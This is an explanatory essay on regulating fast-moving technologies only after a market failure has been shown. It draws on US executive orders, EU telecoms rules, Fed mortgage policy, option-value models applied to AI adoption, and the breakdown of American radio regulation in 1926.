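# Waiting for Demonstrated Market Failure Before Regulating Fast-Moving Technologies

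## What the waiting rule says and where it comes from

The waiting rule is the policy of regulating a new technology only after someone has shown that the market for it is failing. Governments have followed it, sometimes as declared policy and sometimes from habit, in consumer lending, financial derivatives and internet commerce, and it is now a common position on artificial intelligence (AI). The case for it is that officials who regulate early are guessing, and a wrong guess can stifle a useful technology. But supporters seldom say what would count as showing that a market is failing, and the official texts behind the rule differ on this point.

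### Market failure and the timing of rules

A market failure is a case where private dealings leave society worse off than it need be. Economists usually sort market failures into four kinds. The first is spillover harm to people outside the deal, as when a factory's smoke dirties its neighbours' washing and the factory's prices leave out the cost of the soot. The second is market power, which lets a seller dictate terms because buyers have nowhere else to go, as at the only petrol station on an island. The third is hidden information, which spoils a bargain when one side knows something the other cannot easily find out, such as that a used car's gearbox slips. The fourth is the unprotected common resource, which anybody may use and which use wears down, such as a fishing ground where a crew that holds back merely leaves more fish for the rest.

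The Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the White House office that reviews new rules, gives much the same list in *Circular No. A-4* (2023), its manual for federal analysts. The manual adds two qualifications. First, a spillover counts as a failure only because bargaining is costly. If bargaining cost nothing and everyone's property rights were clear, the factory and its neighbours could settle the smoke problem themselves. Second, a market can supply enough information without supplying complete information, since sellers advertise and offer warranties. To show a market failure, one must therefore show that a better arrangement was feasible as well as that the outcome was bad.

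Rules also differ in whether they act before or after harm occurs. Ex ante regulation sets duties in advance, as a building code does. Ex post regulation responds to harm already done, through damages, fines or prosecution. The waiting rule governs when the state may start regulating, and it allows either kind. A government that waits, finds a failure and then writes a building code has followed the rule, even though the code is ex ante.

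This question is now most pressing for frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. The models that fit this definition change, so a finding about this year's models may arrive when their successors are already in use.

### Three versions of the rule

People who invoke the waiting rule may mean any of three versions of it. The mildest, the identification version, requires regulators to identify a market failure before they act, and a well-founded prediction is enough. The harm version requires that somebody has already suffered harm. The proof version also requires that somebody has proved the harm, and usually who caused it, to the standard a court would apply.

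Suppose a factory runs an old boiler beside a row of houses. Under the identification version, an inspector may step in before anything explodes, because the market failure already exists: boilers of this age burst, and the owner would not pay for the neighbours' losses. Under the harm version, the inspector must wait until the boiler bursts. Under the proof version, an investigator must also establish that neglect, rather than an undetectable flaw in the steel, caused the explosion.

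These moments can be years apart, and the harm version by design allows at least one accident. The three versions are easy to confuse because the mildest is reasonable, which makes the others seem reasonable too. Hardly anyone thinks regulators should act without naming a problem, but it does not follow that they should wait for casualties.

### The American texts

*Executive Order 12866*, which President Clinton signed in September 1993, still governs how US agencies justify new rules. Under the order, agencies should issue only rules that are required by law, needed to interpret the law, or made necessary by a "compelling public need", "such as material failures of private markets". Each agency must identify the problem it means to address, including market failures "where applicable", and assess how significant that problem is.

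This is the identification version. The word "only" creates a presumption against regulating, and agencies must weigh the option of not regulating. But a forecast can overcome the presumption. Under the order, agencies must use the "best reasonably obtainable" information about the need for a rule and its consequences, and make a reasoned judgement that the benefits justify the costs. Because the rule does not yet exist, its benefits are predictions. The wording does not require that harm has already occurred, and "such as" makes market failure only one example of public need.

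President George W. Bush tightened the language in 2007, telling agencies to identify in writing the specific market failure or other specific problem. President Obama revoked the change two years later, and the consolidated text in Regulation Writers' *EO12866 amended by EO14215* has the 1993 wording again. Even the tighter language only required agencies to be more precise about the problem and did not address when they could regulate.

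The 1993 order exempted independent regulatory agencies, including the Federal Reserve, the Commodity Futures Trading Commission and the Federal Communications Commission, from White House review of individual rules. President Trump extended that review to most of their work in 2025. For three decades, then, the best-known text on market failure did not cover the regulators of American finance and communications. Any that waited for a market failure to appear before regulating did so by custom or from conviction.

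Circular A-4 gives analysts instructions for carrying out the order. Joseph Cordes, an economist who reviewed a draft of the 2023 edition for OMB, writes in *Revision of Circular A-4 Is Warranted to Reflect the Advances in Scholarship* (2026) that under the original 2003 edition, an analysis should discuss the market failure that justifies regulating. He thinks the 2003 text remains useful but could have been better. The Cato Institute's *Planners Paradox*, a commentary on the 2003 draft, objected that agencies had previously had to explain both the market failure and the need for a federal remedy, whereas the new guidelines allowed weaker rationales.

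In the 2023 edition, OMB broadened the grounds for a rule. It listed market failure as one of five common grounds, alongside behavioural biases (systematic mistakes in people's own choices), better government operations, fairness between groups, and civil rights or democratic values. It also warned analysts against assuming the need for a rule while estimating its effects. Cordes was wary of the behavioural ground, since the experts who write the rules may be biased too. The edition lasted little more than a year. In January 2025 the White House told OMB, in *Executive Order 14192* (2025), to revoke it and reinstate the 2003 text.

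Another provision of the same order mattered more for the waiting rule than the swap of circulars did. An agency that proposes a new regulation must now, with some exceptions, identify at least ten existing ones for repeal. This requirement is the same however well the agency has shown a market failure, so an agency with overwhelming evidence but nothing to repeal is worse placed than one with weak evidence and many obsolete rules.

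The identification version can also be looser in practice than on paper. Lisa Robinson, who has worked on regulatory analysis for four decades, reports that agencies often ignore several of the circular's requirements. In *Guidance Is Not Enough* (2025), she points out that the analyses of many major rules lack reasonably complete estimates of benefits and costs, and some have no figures for benefits at all. At the Federal Reserve, as discussed below, the identification version could also be a good deal stricter.

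The Clinton White House officially stated the harm version in its 1997 internet policy, *A Framework for Global Electronic Commerce*. Its first principles were that the private sector should lead and that governments should avoid undue restrictions. The justification was that internet business models were changing so fast that rules were "likely to be outmoded by the time they are finally enacted". Regulation had to be necessary to "an important goal on which there is a broad consensus", which tends to form late, and none of the five principles mentions market failure.

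The passages on payments and privacy show how the waiting was meant to work. For electronic money, the White House preferred "case-by-case monitoring" in the near term, while conceding that industry self-regulation might not be enough in the long run. For privacy, industry codes and technical tools would come first, and if they could not protect people, "we will reevaluate this policy". It warned more sharply that the collection of data from children needed prompt attention, or else "government action may be required". In each case the government would act only after self-regulation had visibly failed. This is the harm version, or close to it, but not the proof version, because the White House set no standard of proof. It also set no date, measure or office for deciding that self-regulation had failed, so its threat to step in was rather weak.

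The administration also applied this patience unevenly. It backed early legal rules on copyright, electronic contracts and digital signatures, where businesses wanted them. And it was willing to act on a forecast when it expected the harm to come from governments. The drafters said that a strong motive for the whole strategy was to stop taxes, licences and content restrictions before they could "take root".

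### A test that looks ahead

European telecoms law takes market failure just as seriously and handles time differently. Most of the industry grew out of national monopolies, and the cables that reach into homes are expensive to duplicate. The European Commission's *Commission Recommendation (EU) 2020/2245* (2020) sets three criteria that a market must meet before a national regulator may consider ex ante duties there, such as an obligation to let rivals use the network:

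1. Barriers to entry are high and lasting.
2. The market does not tend towards effective competition within the period under review.
3. Competition law alone, which mostly acts ex post, would not deal adequately with the failure.

All three must hold, and the regulator must then also find a firm with significant market power. Every step is a forecast. The European Commission listed markets where it expected the barriers to last another five to ten years, and it discounted legal barriers likely to disappear within five. Nobody has to show that the incumbent has abused its position, since the rule is partly meant to prevent abuse. The third criterion takes into account that court cases may come too slowly when a problem needs frequent or timely intervention.

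A test of this sort can also lead to regulation being withdrawn. In 2020 the European Commission judged that local access, the last stretch of line to the customer, still met the criteria. Wholesale central access, a service handed over to rivals further up the network, no longer did because alternative networks had grown up. The Commission removed it from the list of markets recommended for regulation, along with wholesale charges for connecting voice calls. Five years later BEREC (2025), the association of European telecoms regulators, found that the remaining markets were still at least partially regulated in a significant number of member states, which it attributed to network elements that competitors find hard to copy. BEREC's members have an interest in this conclusion, but the explanation fits the economics of laying cable.

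The three-criteria test is therefore an identification version with a stated time horizon, and it works because telecoms regulators know their industry well. For new markets, something like the waiting rule replaces it. To promote innovation, the European Commission advises against inappropriate ex ante duties where novelty makes demand and entry hard to predict, though it also wants to stop the leading firm from shutting others out. So the forward-looking method is weakest for a young technology, which is the case that matters here.

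### The rule in practice

Scott Alvarez, general counsel of the Federal Reserve, the US central bank, described the waiting rule plainly to the Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission (FCIC), which investigated the crash of 2007 and 2008. The Fed had legal authority to curb abusive mortgage lending, and some years before the crash its staff proposed to use it, mainly by barring loans based on the value of the house without regard to whether the borrower could repay. Senior officials rejected the proposals and made only minor changes to the rules. According to *Credit Expansion*, a chapter of the FCIC's final report, Alvarez attributed this to the mindset of the 1990s and early 2000s, which was that there should be no regulation and "the market should take care of policing, unless there already is an identified problem". His remark was about mortgages, not derivatives, which were the subject of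 a separate dispute.

Alvarez's sentence, like the 1993 order, uses the word "identified", so on its face it describes the identification version. But the Fed already had evidence of predatory lending from its own hearings and from a joint report by the Treasury and the housing department, and it wanted something stronger. Patricia McCoy, a law professor who sat on the Fed's consumer council, told the FCIC that officials dismissed anyone who could not "prove that it is a broad-based problem" threatening the whole system. Margot Saunders, a consumer lawyer, recalled asking at a Fed meeting, "How many anecdotes makes it real?" McCoy and Saunders were critics speaking after the crash, but the position of the Fed chairman, Alan Greenspan, fits their account. He argued that if there was egregious fraud, "what one needs is law enforcement". That is the proof version, with the burden of proof moved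 to the courtroom. In the last years of his tenure, the Fed referred only three lenders to the Justice Department over discriminatory mortgage lending.

Alvarez argued, with some force, that a broad rule might have stopped fair loans, while a detailed one would have been easy to get around. But rules would have been just as hard to draft after the harm, and the Fed did issue broad rules a year after the subprime market (the market in loans to borrowers with weak credit) had shut down. Brooksley Born (2013), a former regulator who served on the inquiry commission, blamed the crisis on thirty years of deregulatory pressure in finance. Her charge is broader than Alvarez's, but both emphasize a climate of opinion, and neither suggests that a statute made the Fed wait.

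### The Collingridge dilemma

The same difficulty underlies all these texts. David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology policy, described it in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). Early in a technology's life, it is easy to steer, but nobody understands its effects well enough to know which way to steer it. By the time the effects are plain, firms, habits and investments have grown up around the technology and made change slow and expensive.

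Under the harm and proof versions of the waiting rule, regulators accept the second half of this dilemma to escape the first. A respectable reason to do so is what economists call option value, the benefit of keeping a decision open until more is known. Under the identification version, regulators take the opposite risk by acting on incomplete understanding. Much of the current dispute over how much evidence AI rules require is about which of these errors is worse.

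Collingridge's point applies to regulators as well as firms. The 1997 Framework recognized this for tariffs, and called for the world to declare the internet a tariff-free zone quickly, before "vested interests form to protect those tariffs". It did not apply the same reasoning to the companies whose privacy practices it proposed monitoring, although a business built on collecting personal data acquires vested interests too.

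The second half of the dilemma is much more serious in some cases than in others. A central bank can rewrite a lending rule within months once its board agrees, though it cannot undo the loans already made. A country that has laid its railways to the wrong gauge may still be using them a century later. Collingridge advised preferring choices that are easy to correct later, which requires some idea at the outset of which choices those are.

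## When waiting pays: the arithmetic

A choice is worth more if people can correct it later, and since 1974 economists have had a way to calculate how much more. Arrow and Fisher (1974), in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, studied the choice between preserving a natural area and developing it when the future value of the preserved area is unknown and development cannot be reversed. Henry (1974), in *Investment decisions under uncertainty*, studied a ring road around Paris that would destroy public forest. Both found that planners who replace uncertain future values with their averages will take the irreversible step too often, even if they do not mind risk.

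Suppose a dam would bring a net gain of $10 million, whether the government builds it now or in ten years. The valley behind it, if left alone, will be worth either $4 million or $14 million, with equal odds, and in ten years everyone will know which. The average is $9 million, so a planner who goes by averages builds the dam today. A planner who waits builds it only if the valley proves to be worth $4 million, and ends up with either $10 million or $14 million, which is $12 million on average. Waiting therefore yields an average of $2 million more than building today, and this difference is the option value.

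Waiting is useful only if the planner learns something in the meantime. If ten years would teach nobody anything about the valley, the planner might as well build now. The OECD makes this point to government analysts in *Cost-Benefit Analysis and the Environment* and adds that the size of the gain is an empirical question. According to *The Irreversibility Effect Revisited*, a paper from the research institute Resources for the Future, the principle holds more widely than economists had recognized but fails when people are very reluctant to shift consumption from one period to another.

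Supporters of the waiting rule apply the argument about the dam to regulation. Firms cannot recover what they spend on compliance, so supporters say the government should wait until it knows that it needs the regulation. But the argument was originally a defence of the forest, and whether it favours waiting depends on which is harder to undo, the regulation or the harm it would prevent.

### Two kinds of permanence

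Robert Pindyck, an economist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, included a reason to wait and a reason to hurry in one calculation. Waiting can pay because a regulation imposes sunk costs, which nobody can recover, such as the price of the scrubbers that a coal plant must install. But pollution can also do permanent damage, so adopting a regulation today brings a "sunk benefit". Pindyck (2001), in *Optimal Timing Problems in Environmental Economics*, points out that ordinary cost-benefit analysis ignores both because it is used to decide whether to adopt a policy, not when.

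In the example, firms emit 300,000 tons a year of a pollutant that builds up in the environment. Each ton does $20 of damage a year while it remains, and 2 per cent of the stock decays each year. Future money is discounted at 4 per cent a year. A ban would cost society K = $2 billion immediately, and none of that could be recovered. In ten years the damage per ton will change permanently to either $10 or $30 a year, with equal probability.

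Decay and discounting together shrink a ton's yearly damage by 6 per cent a year, so its lifetime damage is $20 divided by 0.06, or about $333. A year's emissions therefore do $100 million of damage. Stopping them for ever is worth $100 million divided by 0.04, or $2.5 billion. A ban today costs $2 billion, leaving a net benefit of $0.5 billion, so an ordinary analysis would favour it.

Suppose the government waits ten years. If the damage turns out to be $30 a ton, a ban will be worth $3.75 billion, or $1.75 billion after its cost. If the damage is $10, a ban will be worth only $1.25 billion, and the government will drop the idea. The average of $1.75 billion and nothing is $0.875 billion, which is worth $0.587 billion today. Waiting is therefore worth $0.087 billion more than acting now, even though the ban looked worthwhile from the start and the pollution continues in the meantime.

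Waiting wins by only a thin margin, and a more persistent pollutant can reverse the result. If the stock decays at 1 per cent a year instead of 2, a ban today is worth $1 billion and waiting is worth $0.838 billion, so acting now wins by $0.162 billion. Slower decay also makes each ton more harmful in total, so this comparison does not perfectly isolate the effect of permanence. Waiting is favored when the cost of the ban cannot be recovered. If decay stays at 2 per cent but a government that regrets the ban can recover 90 per cent of its cost in year ten, acting now wins by $0.098 billion. The two options break even at a refund of about three quarters.

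The government may also choose a partial ban. When Pindyck assumed that each further ton costs more to cut than the last, waiting was still better if the first ton cost $4,000, but not if it cost $1,000. So one answer to uncertainty is to take the cheap steps early, an option people tend to miss when they debate whether to regulate at all.

Pindyck also built a fuller model in which the government may act at any date. Balikcioglu, Fackler and Pindyck (2011), in *Solving optimal timing problems in environmental economics*, reported an error in Pindyck's published formulas for this model and solved the problem numerically instead. The original result, that with the main set of inputs it was best to wait until a policy's benefits were more than twice its cost, is therefore not reliable. The error does not affect the ten-year example.

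### Why only the good news counts

In the example, waiting becomes more valuable when the later damage is more uncertain, even though the worst case is worse. If the damage is either $0 or $40 a ton instead of $10 or $30, the average is still $20, but the advantage of waiting rises from $0.087 billion to $0.506 billion.

Waiting postpones the ban and lets the government drop it if the news is good. Postponement allows ten more years of emissions, which do $0.824 billion of extra damage on average, and saves $0.659 billion by delaying the ban's cost, for a net loss of $0.165 billion. Some of that pollution outlasts the ten years, so it does more harm if the news is bad and less if it is good, but these differences cancel as long as the average stays at $20. The chance to drop the ban is worth about $0.25 billion today when the low figure is $10, and about $0.67 billion when it is $0. The high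 figure does not affect that value, because the government would impose the ban at either $30 or $40, so with the average held fixed, only the low figure changes the result.

Pindyck calls this the "good news principle", reversing the name of a finding about business investment by Ben Bernanke, later chairman of the Federal Reserve. In *Irreversibility, Uncertainty, and Cyclical Investment*, Bernanke (1980) argued that a firm should commit money it cannot recover only when the cost of delaying the project exceeds the value of the information it would gain by waiting. Such a firm has a reason to wait only if there might be bad news. Pindyck's name is reversed because light damage is good news for society, even though it is bad news for whoever has already paid for the ban.

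The principle supports the waiting rule as long as the damage is gradual. In Pindyck's example, ten years of delay add ten years of emissions, and a ban in year ten prevents all later emissions. Bad news raises the cost of those ten years of emissions, but only to about $1.13 billion when the later damage is $30 a ton. A sudden disaster could cost far more. Suppose there were also a 1 per cent chance that, during the ten years, the pollutant would cause a loss with a present value of $10 billion, which an immediate ban would have prevented. The expected loss of $0.1 billion would exceed the $0.087 billion advantage of waiting.

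Climate economists face the same trade-off. *Deep Learning for Solving and Estimating Dynamic Models in Economics and Finance* (2026), a guide to computational methods, explains that waiting can be the best policy when learning is fast and the climate changes slowly, while slow learning and a risk of fast tipping points favour early action. Under realistic assumptions about the climate, the studies it draws on mostly find that the irreversible damage matters more.

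### A model with sudden harm

The model below puts a sudden loss at the centre and leaves out nearly everything else. It is an illustration with invented numbers, and it does not come from any of the papers discussed here. A government must decide whether to regulate a new technology now or wait. Five quantities matter:

- K is the cost of a rule, including any benefits lost because the rule slows the technology down.
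- p is the chance that the technology is dangerous.
- s is the chance that, if it is dangerous, serious harm comes before a warning has led to a rule in force.
- L is the loss if that harm happens.
- e is the chance that a rule made early works.

A government that acts now pays K for certain. It still suffers the loss L if the technology is dangerous, the early rule fails and the harm arrives. Its expected cost is K + p(1 − e)sL.

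A government that waits loses nothing if the technology is safe. If the technology is dangerous, the government loses L with probability s and also incurs K, because either a warning or a disaster will lead it to regulate. Its expected cost is p(sL + K).

Comparing the two, the government should wait only if

e·s·L < K(1 − p)/p.

The left side is the loss that an early rule is expected to prevent if the technology is dangerous. The right side is the cost of the rule multiplied by the odds that the technology is safe. In the ideal case for the waiting rule, every danger becomes apparent in time, so s and the left side are both zero and waiting is always the better choice.

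Suppose K = 10, p = 0.2, s = 0.05 and L = 1,000. The odds are four to one that the technology is safe, so the threshold is 40. If an early rule is sure to work, the left side is 50 and the government should act, because acting costs 10 and waiting costs 12. If an early rule has only a 50% chance of working, the left side is 25 and the government should wait, because acting now costs 15 and waiting still costs 12. The break-even value of e is 0.8. How often early rules work is therefore as important as how bad the harm would be, and a later section covers the evidence.

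The answer also depends heavily on p. With K and L as before, the table gives the smallest s that would justify acting now.

| Chance the technology is dangerous (p) | Threshold for e·s·L | Smallest s, if an early rule is sure to work | Smallest s, if it has an even chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 190 | 0.19 | 0.38 |
| 0.1 | 90 | 0.09 | 0.18 |
| 0.2 | 40 | 0.04 | 0.08 |
| 0.5 | 10 | 0.01 | 0.02 |

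A regulator who sees a 5% chance that a technology is dangerous and has little confidence in early rules should wait, unless a dangerous technology would have nearly a 40% chance of causing harm before the government could respond.

The value of s depends partly on the government's response delay, the time from the first credible warning to a rule in force. Suppose a dangerous technology has a 1 per cent chance of causing the disaster in each year without a rule. If the delay is five years, s is about 0.05, and if it is ten years, s is nearly 0.10. In the case where an early rule has an even chance of working, the longer delay raises the left side from 25 to about 48, which is enough to make acting early better than waiting. A slow government therefore has more reason to start early, though it may also be worse at writing early rules.

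Some of the model's assumptions favour acting and others favour waiting. The model gives a cost in ten years the same weight as a cost today, whereas discounting future costs would favour waiting, as it does in Pindyck's example. The government in the model is also indifferent to risk, so it treats a 5 per cent chance of losing 1,000 the same as a certain loss of 50. The case for acting is stronger if people would pay extra to avoid ruin.

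In the model, the rule also costs the same whenever the government adopts it, and none of that money can be recovered. If the government could recover half of K after finding the technology safe, the threshold would fall from 40 to 20, and a rule with an even chance of working would meet it. The case for acting early is also stronger if, as Collingridge worried, change gets more expensive once an industry has settled around a technology. In the same example, acting now would be better if the early rule cost 10 and the late one cost more than 25.

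Two assumptions in the model are harder to adjust for. The first is that a late rule always works, which makes waiting look better than it should. The second is that regulating doesn't change how quickly the government learns whether the technology is dangerous, although a strict rule may keep the technology out of the places where its faults would show.

The model also doesn't provide a value for L. With a large enough L, a very small chance of danger can justify almost any rule, so an advocate can win the argument by naming a bigger disaster. The inequality is most useful for finding where two people disagree. Someone who wants rules now and someone who wants to wait may agree about L and differ over s, or agree about both and differ over whether officials can write a rule that works. The values of s and L for frontier AI need a separate section.

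### Making the technology wait

In these calculations, the technology spreads while the government decides. Option value can also be a reason to hold back the technology. *Regulating Transformative Technologies* (Acemoglu and Lensman, 2023) makes that case for a technology such as generative AI, which raises growth across the economy but may have seriously harmful uses.

Their economy has many sectors, and each can keep an old technology or switch to a new one that improves faster. Nobody knows at first whether the new technology will lead to a disaster, a term they use broadly for harms such as disinformation or AI-aided cyberattacks. If a disaster comes, some of the sectors that have switched cannot switch back. In one of their examples, schools may be unable to withdraw chatbots from teaching even after it becomes clear that they harm learning. The damage is proportional to how capable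 the technology has become.

A sector should switch to the new technology when the extra output it would gain exceeds the expected loss. That loss depends on the current probability of a disaster, the chance that the sector could not switch back, and the lasting harm that would follow. Each year without a disaster is some evidence that none is coming, which lowers the expected loss. Sectors should therefore adopt one after another, beginning with those where a disaster would do the least damage. Adoption starts slowly and speeds up once people are fairly sure that no disaster is coming.

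Acemoglu and Lensman illustrate this with an initial 20 per cent chance that a disaster lies ahead, an average wait of 20 years before it strikes, and a one in two chance that a sector gets stuck. The chance that a disaster lies ahead falls to about 8 per cent after 20 years without one, and to about 3 per cent after 40. If the old technology grows at 2 per cent a year and the new one at 2.6 per cent, full adoption should take about 40 years, or almost 60 if the new one grows at 3.8 per cent.

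Faster growth can justify slower adoption for two reasons. First, a technology that improves faster also does more damage when it goes wrong, because the damage grows with its capabilities. Second, when the benefits grow almost as fast as people discount the future, postponing them by a few years loses little of their value. The result requires damage that outweighs the technology's benefits, and it holds only after some point in time, because early on the faster technology's lead can speed up adoption instead. In the version published the following year, Acemoglu and Lensman (2024) say explicitly that the damage must be large.

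The 60 years should not be taken literally, because in the model adoption falls to zero as the new technology's growth rate approaches the discount rate, and in the example these rates are 3.8 and 4 per cent. The direction of the result is more secure than its size, but even the direction depends on the assumption that years without visible harm are evidence that the technology is safer. If a danger can build up unseen, as losses can in a financial contract, those years are much weaker evidence.

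Without regulation, firms adopt a new technology too early because they bear only part of the damage. They may also adopt it in the wrong order across sectors. Acemoglu and Lensman give the example of pervasive disinformation on social media, which could be disastrous for democracy but profitable for the platforms. They show that taxes on use, set separately for each sector, could correct this, but a regulator would need to know a great deal about each sector to set them. A simpler alternative is to allow use in low-damage sectors and bar it in the others until a set date. They call this a regulatory sandbox, although the term more often means a supervised trial.

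The policy is nearly the reverse of the waiting rule, which lets the technology go ahead while the government looks for evidence of harm. This policy holds back the riskiest uses until enough time has passed without a disaster. Both are based on the value of learning before doing something permanent, but they differ in whether they treat regulation or the technology as permanent.

### Harms that appear only in use

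Acemoglu and Lensman assume that society learns about the danger at the same rate however widely it uses the technology. Joshua Gans, an economist at the University of Toronto, responds to that assumption in *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption* (2024). He calls this kind of learning "lab learning" and contrasts it with learning by doing, in which harms become apparent only when people use a technology in practice. Laboratory tests may show that a chatbot gives bad medical advice, but they are much less likely to show how a generation of students will behave when all of them have one.

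In Gans's model there are two periods. In the first, the regulator chooses how widely to deploy AI. If AI is harmful, the wider the deployment, the more likely the regulator is to find out before the second period. When the regulator can reverse deployment, this favours speed. Suppose full use of AI brings a benefit of 1 in each period, does damage of 5 if it turns out harmful, and the second period counts for nine tenths of the first. A regulator who could learn nothing would deploy only if the chance of harm were below 20 per cent. With learning by doing, the cut-off rises to about 32 per cent. At a 30 per cent chance of harm, the regulator expects to lose 0.5 in the first period and gain 0.63 from continuing in the second if all goes well. (The 2024 draft prints the formula for this cut-off with a sign error. The figures here follow from the payoffs that Gans sets out.)

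Under the same numbers, a regulator who cannot reverse deployment should be cautious, but should not always ban the technology. At a 15 per cent chance of harm, a regulator who could learn nothing would deploy fully, while one who learns by doing would stop at about three quarters of full deployment. At 22 per cent, the first would not deploy at all, while the second would deploy somewhat less than half, accepting an expected loss in order to learn whether the technology is harmful. At slightly higher probabilities, neither would deploy.

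*Learning about potential harms from artificial intelligence*, a plain-language summary from Economic Policy, the journal that held the discussion of Gans's paper, concludes that the reason to pause AI is to learn during the pause. If nobody can learn anything then, there is no reason to pause unless one is very worried. The OECD makes the same point about delay, and it applies equally to governments waiting for a market failure, which gain no option value if they don't collect evidence while they wait.

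Gans's argument is strongest for harms that grow with use and stop when use stops, such as misinformation or disruption in schools. In the model, the regulator can tolerate the first period of harm in order to gain information. That is hard to accept if the first sign of trouble could be a disaster, but Gans's introduction attributes the recent calls for regulation mainly to more ordinary harms, such as job losses and threats to cybersecurity. The two papers therefore disagree less than their titles suggest. Gans has the better case when deployment is easy to reverse and the harm shows up only in use, while Acemoglu and Lensman have the better case when deployment is hard to reverse and tests can find the danger first. The difficult case is a permanent harm that shows up only in use, because even a cautious first step may cause it.

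A limited release is the natural compromise. Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles (2025), in *Regulating Artificial Intelligence*, propose that a regulator either approve a new AI product at once or require a test on a group of a stated size, then use the results to approve or withdraw it. In their analysis, taxes on harm would not work because the regulator cannot see how risky the developer thinks the product is. Their model shares a weakness with Gans's, since both assume that a developer can take back a first release without lasting effects. In their model, if a harm appears only when everyone uses the product, only a full release can reveal it.

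In *Technology Speed Limits*, Koh and Sanguanmoo (2026) allow for learning both from use and from the passage of time. They propose a cap on how much a technology may scale up in each period, which the regulator adjusts as evidence comes in. Going slowly has option value, because a society that has scaled up less has less to regret if bad news arrives. Among the policies they consider, this one gives the best worst-case guarantee when the regulator does not know what the firm knows, and the regulator has no incentive to abandon it later. They do not say how high the cap should be. In June 2026, they thought the 2023 call to pause training of the largest AI models had been premature, because further scaling had taught people a great deal and had not by then caused significant harm.

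Waiting can increase protection as well as knowledge, but only if somebody uses the time to develop safeguards. Gan (2026), in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, asks what a regulator could promise if it capped the monthly chance of an AI catastrophe and also limited how far a leading laboratory could fall behind schedule. In Gan's scenario, without further safety work, the most advanced model would be about 57 times riskier than the cap allows, so researchers would have to halve the risk almost six times. If the laboratory devoted all its computing power to safety, that would take about 17 months, within the 30-month limit on development. If safety research proved half as productive as assumed, the work would take more than 34 months and the regulator could not enforce both limits. The inputs are the judgements of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and nobody has measured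 how much a month of safety research reduces risk.

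## A failure visible at once: American radio, 1912 to 1927

Waiting is the better choice when a danger shows itself early and the damage stops as soon as somebody acts. American radio in the 1920s came close to meeting both conditions. Broadcasting grew up under a law meant for ships, and when the controls collapsed in July 1926, anyone with a receiver could hear the interference. Congress passed a new law within eight months. Scholars still disagree about what had failed, however, and the regulation that Congress introduced lasted long after the interference had ended.

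### A law meant for ships

Congress passed the Radio Act of 1912 four months after the *Titanic* sank, to honour international agreements on wireless. Most of its rules concerned distress calls, messages between ship and shore, and keeping private operators away from the navy's signals. Anyone running a station needed a licence from the Secretary of Commerce, but Congress gave him no grounds for refusing one. Congress did not yet foresee broadcasting to the public, as Kahn (1984) explains in *Documents of American Broadcasting*.

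The gap did no harm while there were more wavelengths than stations. In November 1920, KDKA in Pittsburgh began regular broadcasts. By the end of 1921 fewer than 50 other stations had joined it, and a year later there were more than 500, nearly all crowded onto two or three wavelengths. Herbert Hoover, then Secretary of Commerce, called a conference, which asked Congress to give him proper authority, according to the department's Radio Service Bulletin (1922). A congressman introduced a bill that year, but Congress was slow to act. In *The Urgent Need for Radio Legislation*, Hoover described the state of radio in 1923 as "simply intolerable".

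### How the controls came apart

The Intercity Radio Company sent wireless telegraph messages between New York and other cities. When its licence ran out in November 1921, Hoover refused to renew it because he could find no wavelength on which the company would not disturb other stations. The company sued, and in *Hoover v. Intercity Radio Co. Inc* (1923) the federal appeals court in Washington ruled that Hoover had to license every applicant who met the terms of the Act. The Attorney General had given the same opinion in October 1912, two months after the Act passed, so this gap in the law had been on record for eight years when KDKA went on the air.

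The judges did remark that the Secretary could choose the wavelength likely to cause the least interference. Hoover relied on this to open a much wider band, assign each station a frequency (its position on the dial, equivalent to its wavelength), and make stations share time where there was no room. Most cooperated. But by November 1925 there were almost 600 stations and 175 applications for more. Every channel was occupied, so Hoover stopped issuing new licences.

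The Zenith Radio Corporation then tested his authority. Its licence allowed it two hours a week, from ten to midnight on Thursdays, and only when General Electric did not want those hours for its Denver station. In December 1925 Zenith broadcast at other times, on a wavelength set aside for Canada, and the government prosecuted. A federal judge in Chicago found for the company in *United States v. Zenith Radio Corporation* (1926). He held that Congress had written the regulations into the Act itself and had withheld from the Secretary any power to add to them. He also held that Congress had given the Secretary no standard for dividing hours between Zenith and General Electric, and that a court could not convict anyone of a crime under a law that vague.

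Hoover asked the Justice Department what powers he had left. On 8 July 1926 the Acting Attorney General, William Donovan, replied that a broadcaster needed a licence, but that Hoover could not refuse it, put a time limit on it, use it to fix the station's hours or power, or hold the station to the wavelength he had assigned. The next day Hoover gave up regulating and urged the stations to regulate themselves.

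### Seven months of noise

Almost 200 new stations went on the air before the following February, and existing ones changed frequency and raised their power at will. "With everybody on the air, nobody could be heard," the U.S. Supreme Court said in 1943. The Federal Radio Commission (1927), which had to clear up afterwards, counted 129 stations broadcasting between the authorised frequencies. Each interfered with three channels, its own and the nearest regular one on either side. By another count, 41 American stations were on or overlapping the six wavelengths left to Canada.

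Congress had almost acted already. The House had passed a bill in March 1926 and the Senate another on 2 July, six days before Donovan's opinion, but the session ended before the two chambers could agree on whether the Secretary or a new commission should be in charge. In December President Coolidge asked Congress to finish the legislation. The interference ended an argument that was already five years old, and Coolidge signed the Radio Act on 23 February 1927.

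The final text was a compromise. For one year, a five-member Federal Radio Commission would decide who could broadcast, and then the Secretary would take over most of the work. The commission was to grant licences as the "public interest, convenience, or necessity" required, but Congress did not define those words.

The commission first met on 15 March 1927, in rooms borrowed from the Commerce Department because it had little money. It had to fit 732 stations onto 89 wavelengths, or about eight to a wavelength, and had no power to buy any of them out. Stations far enough apart could use the same wavelength, and others could take turns. Widening the band would have made more room, but the industry opposed this at public hearings. So the commission cleared the Canadian channels, returned the 129 stray stations to authorised frequencies, cut some stations' power in residential districts, and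 gave every station a new allocation from 15 June. It had no regular engineering division until August 1928, according to its *FRC Annual Report* (1928).

The commissioners had to judge the value of programs as well as settle engineering questions. One of them, Henry Bellows, asked an audience of women voters how he was supposed to weigh grand opera against lectures on hog diseases.

### Why nobody doubted the failure

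Listeners could tell that radio was failing without a study, because they heard two stations at once or a whistle in place of music. Senators heard the same interference as farmers, and the evidence did not depend on records that only broadcasters held. Even under the proof version of the waiting rule, the case for regulation would have been easy to make.

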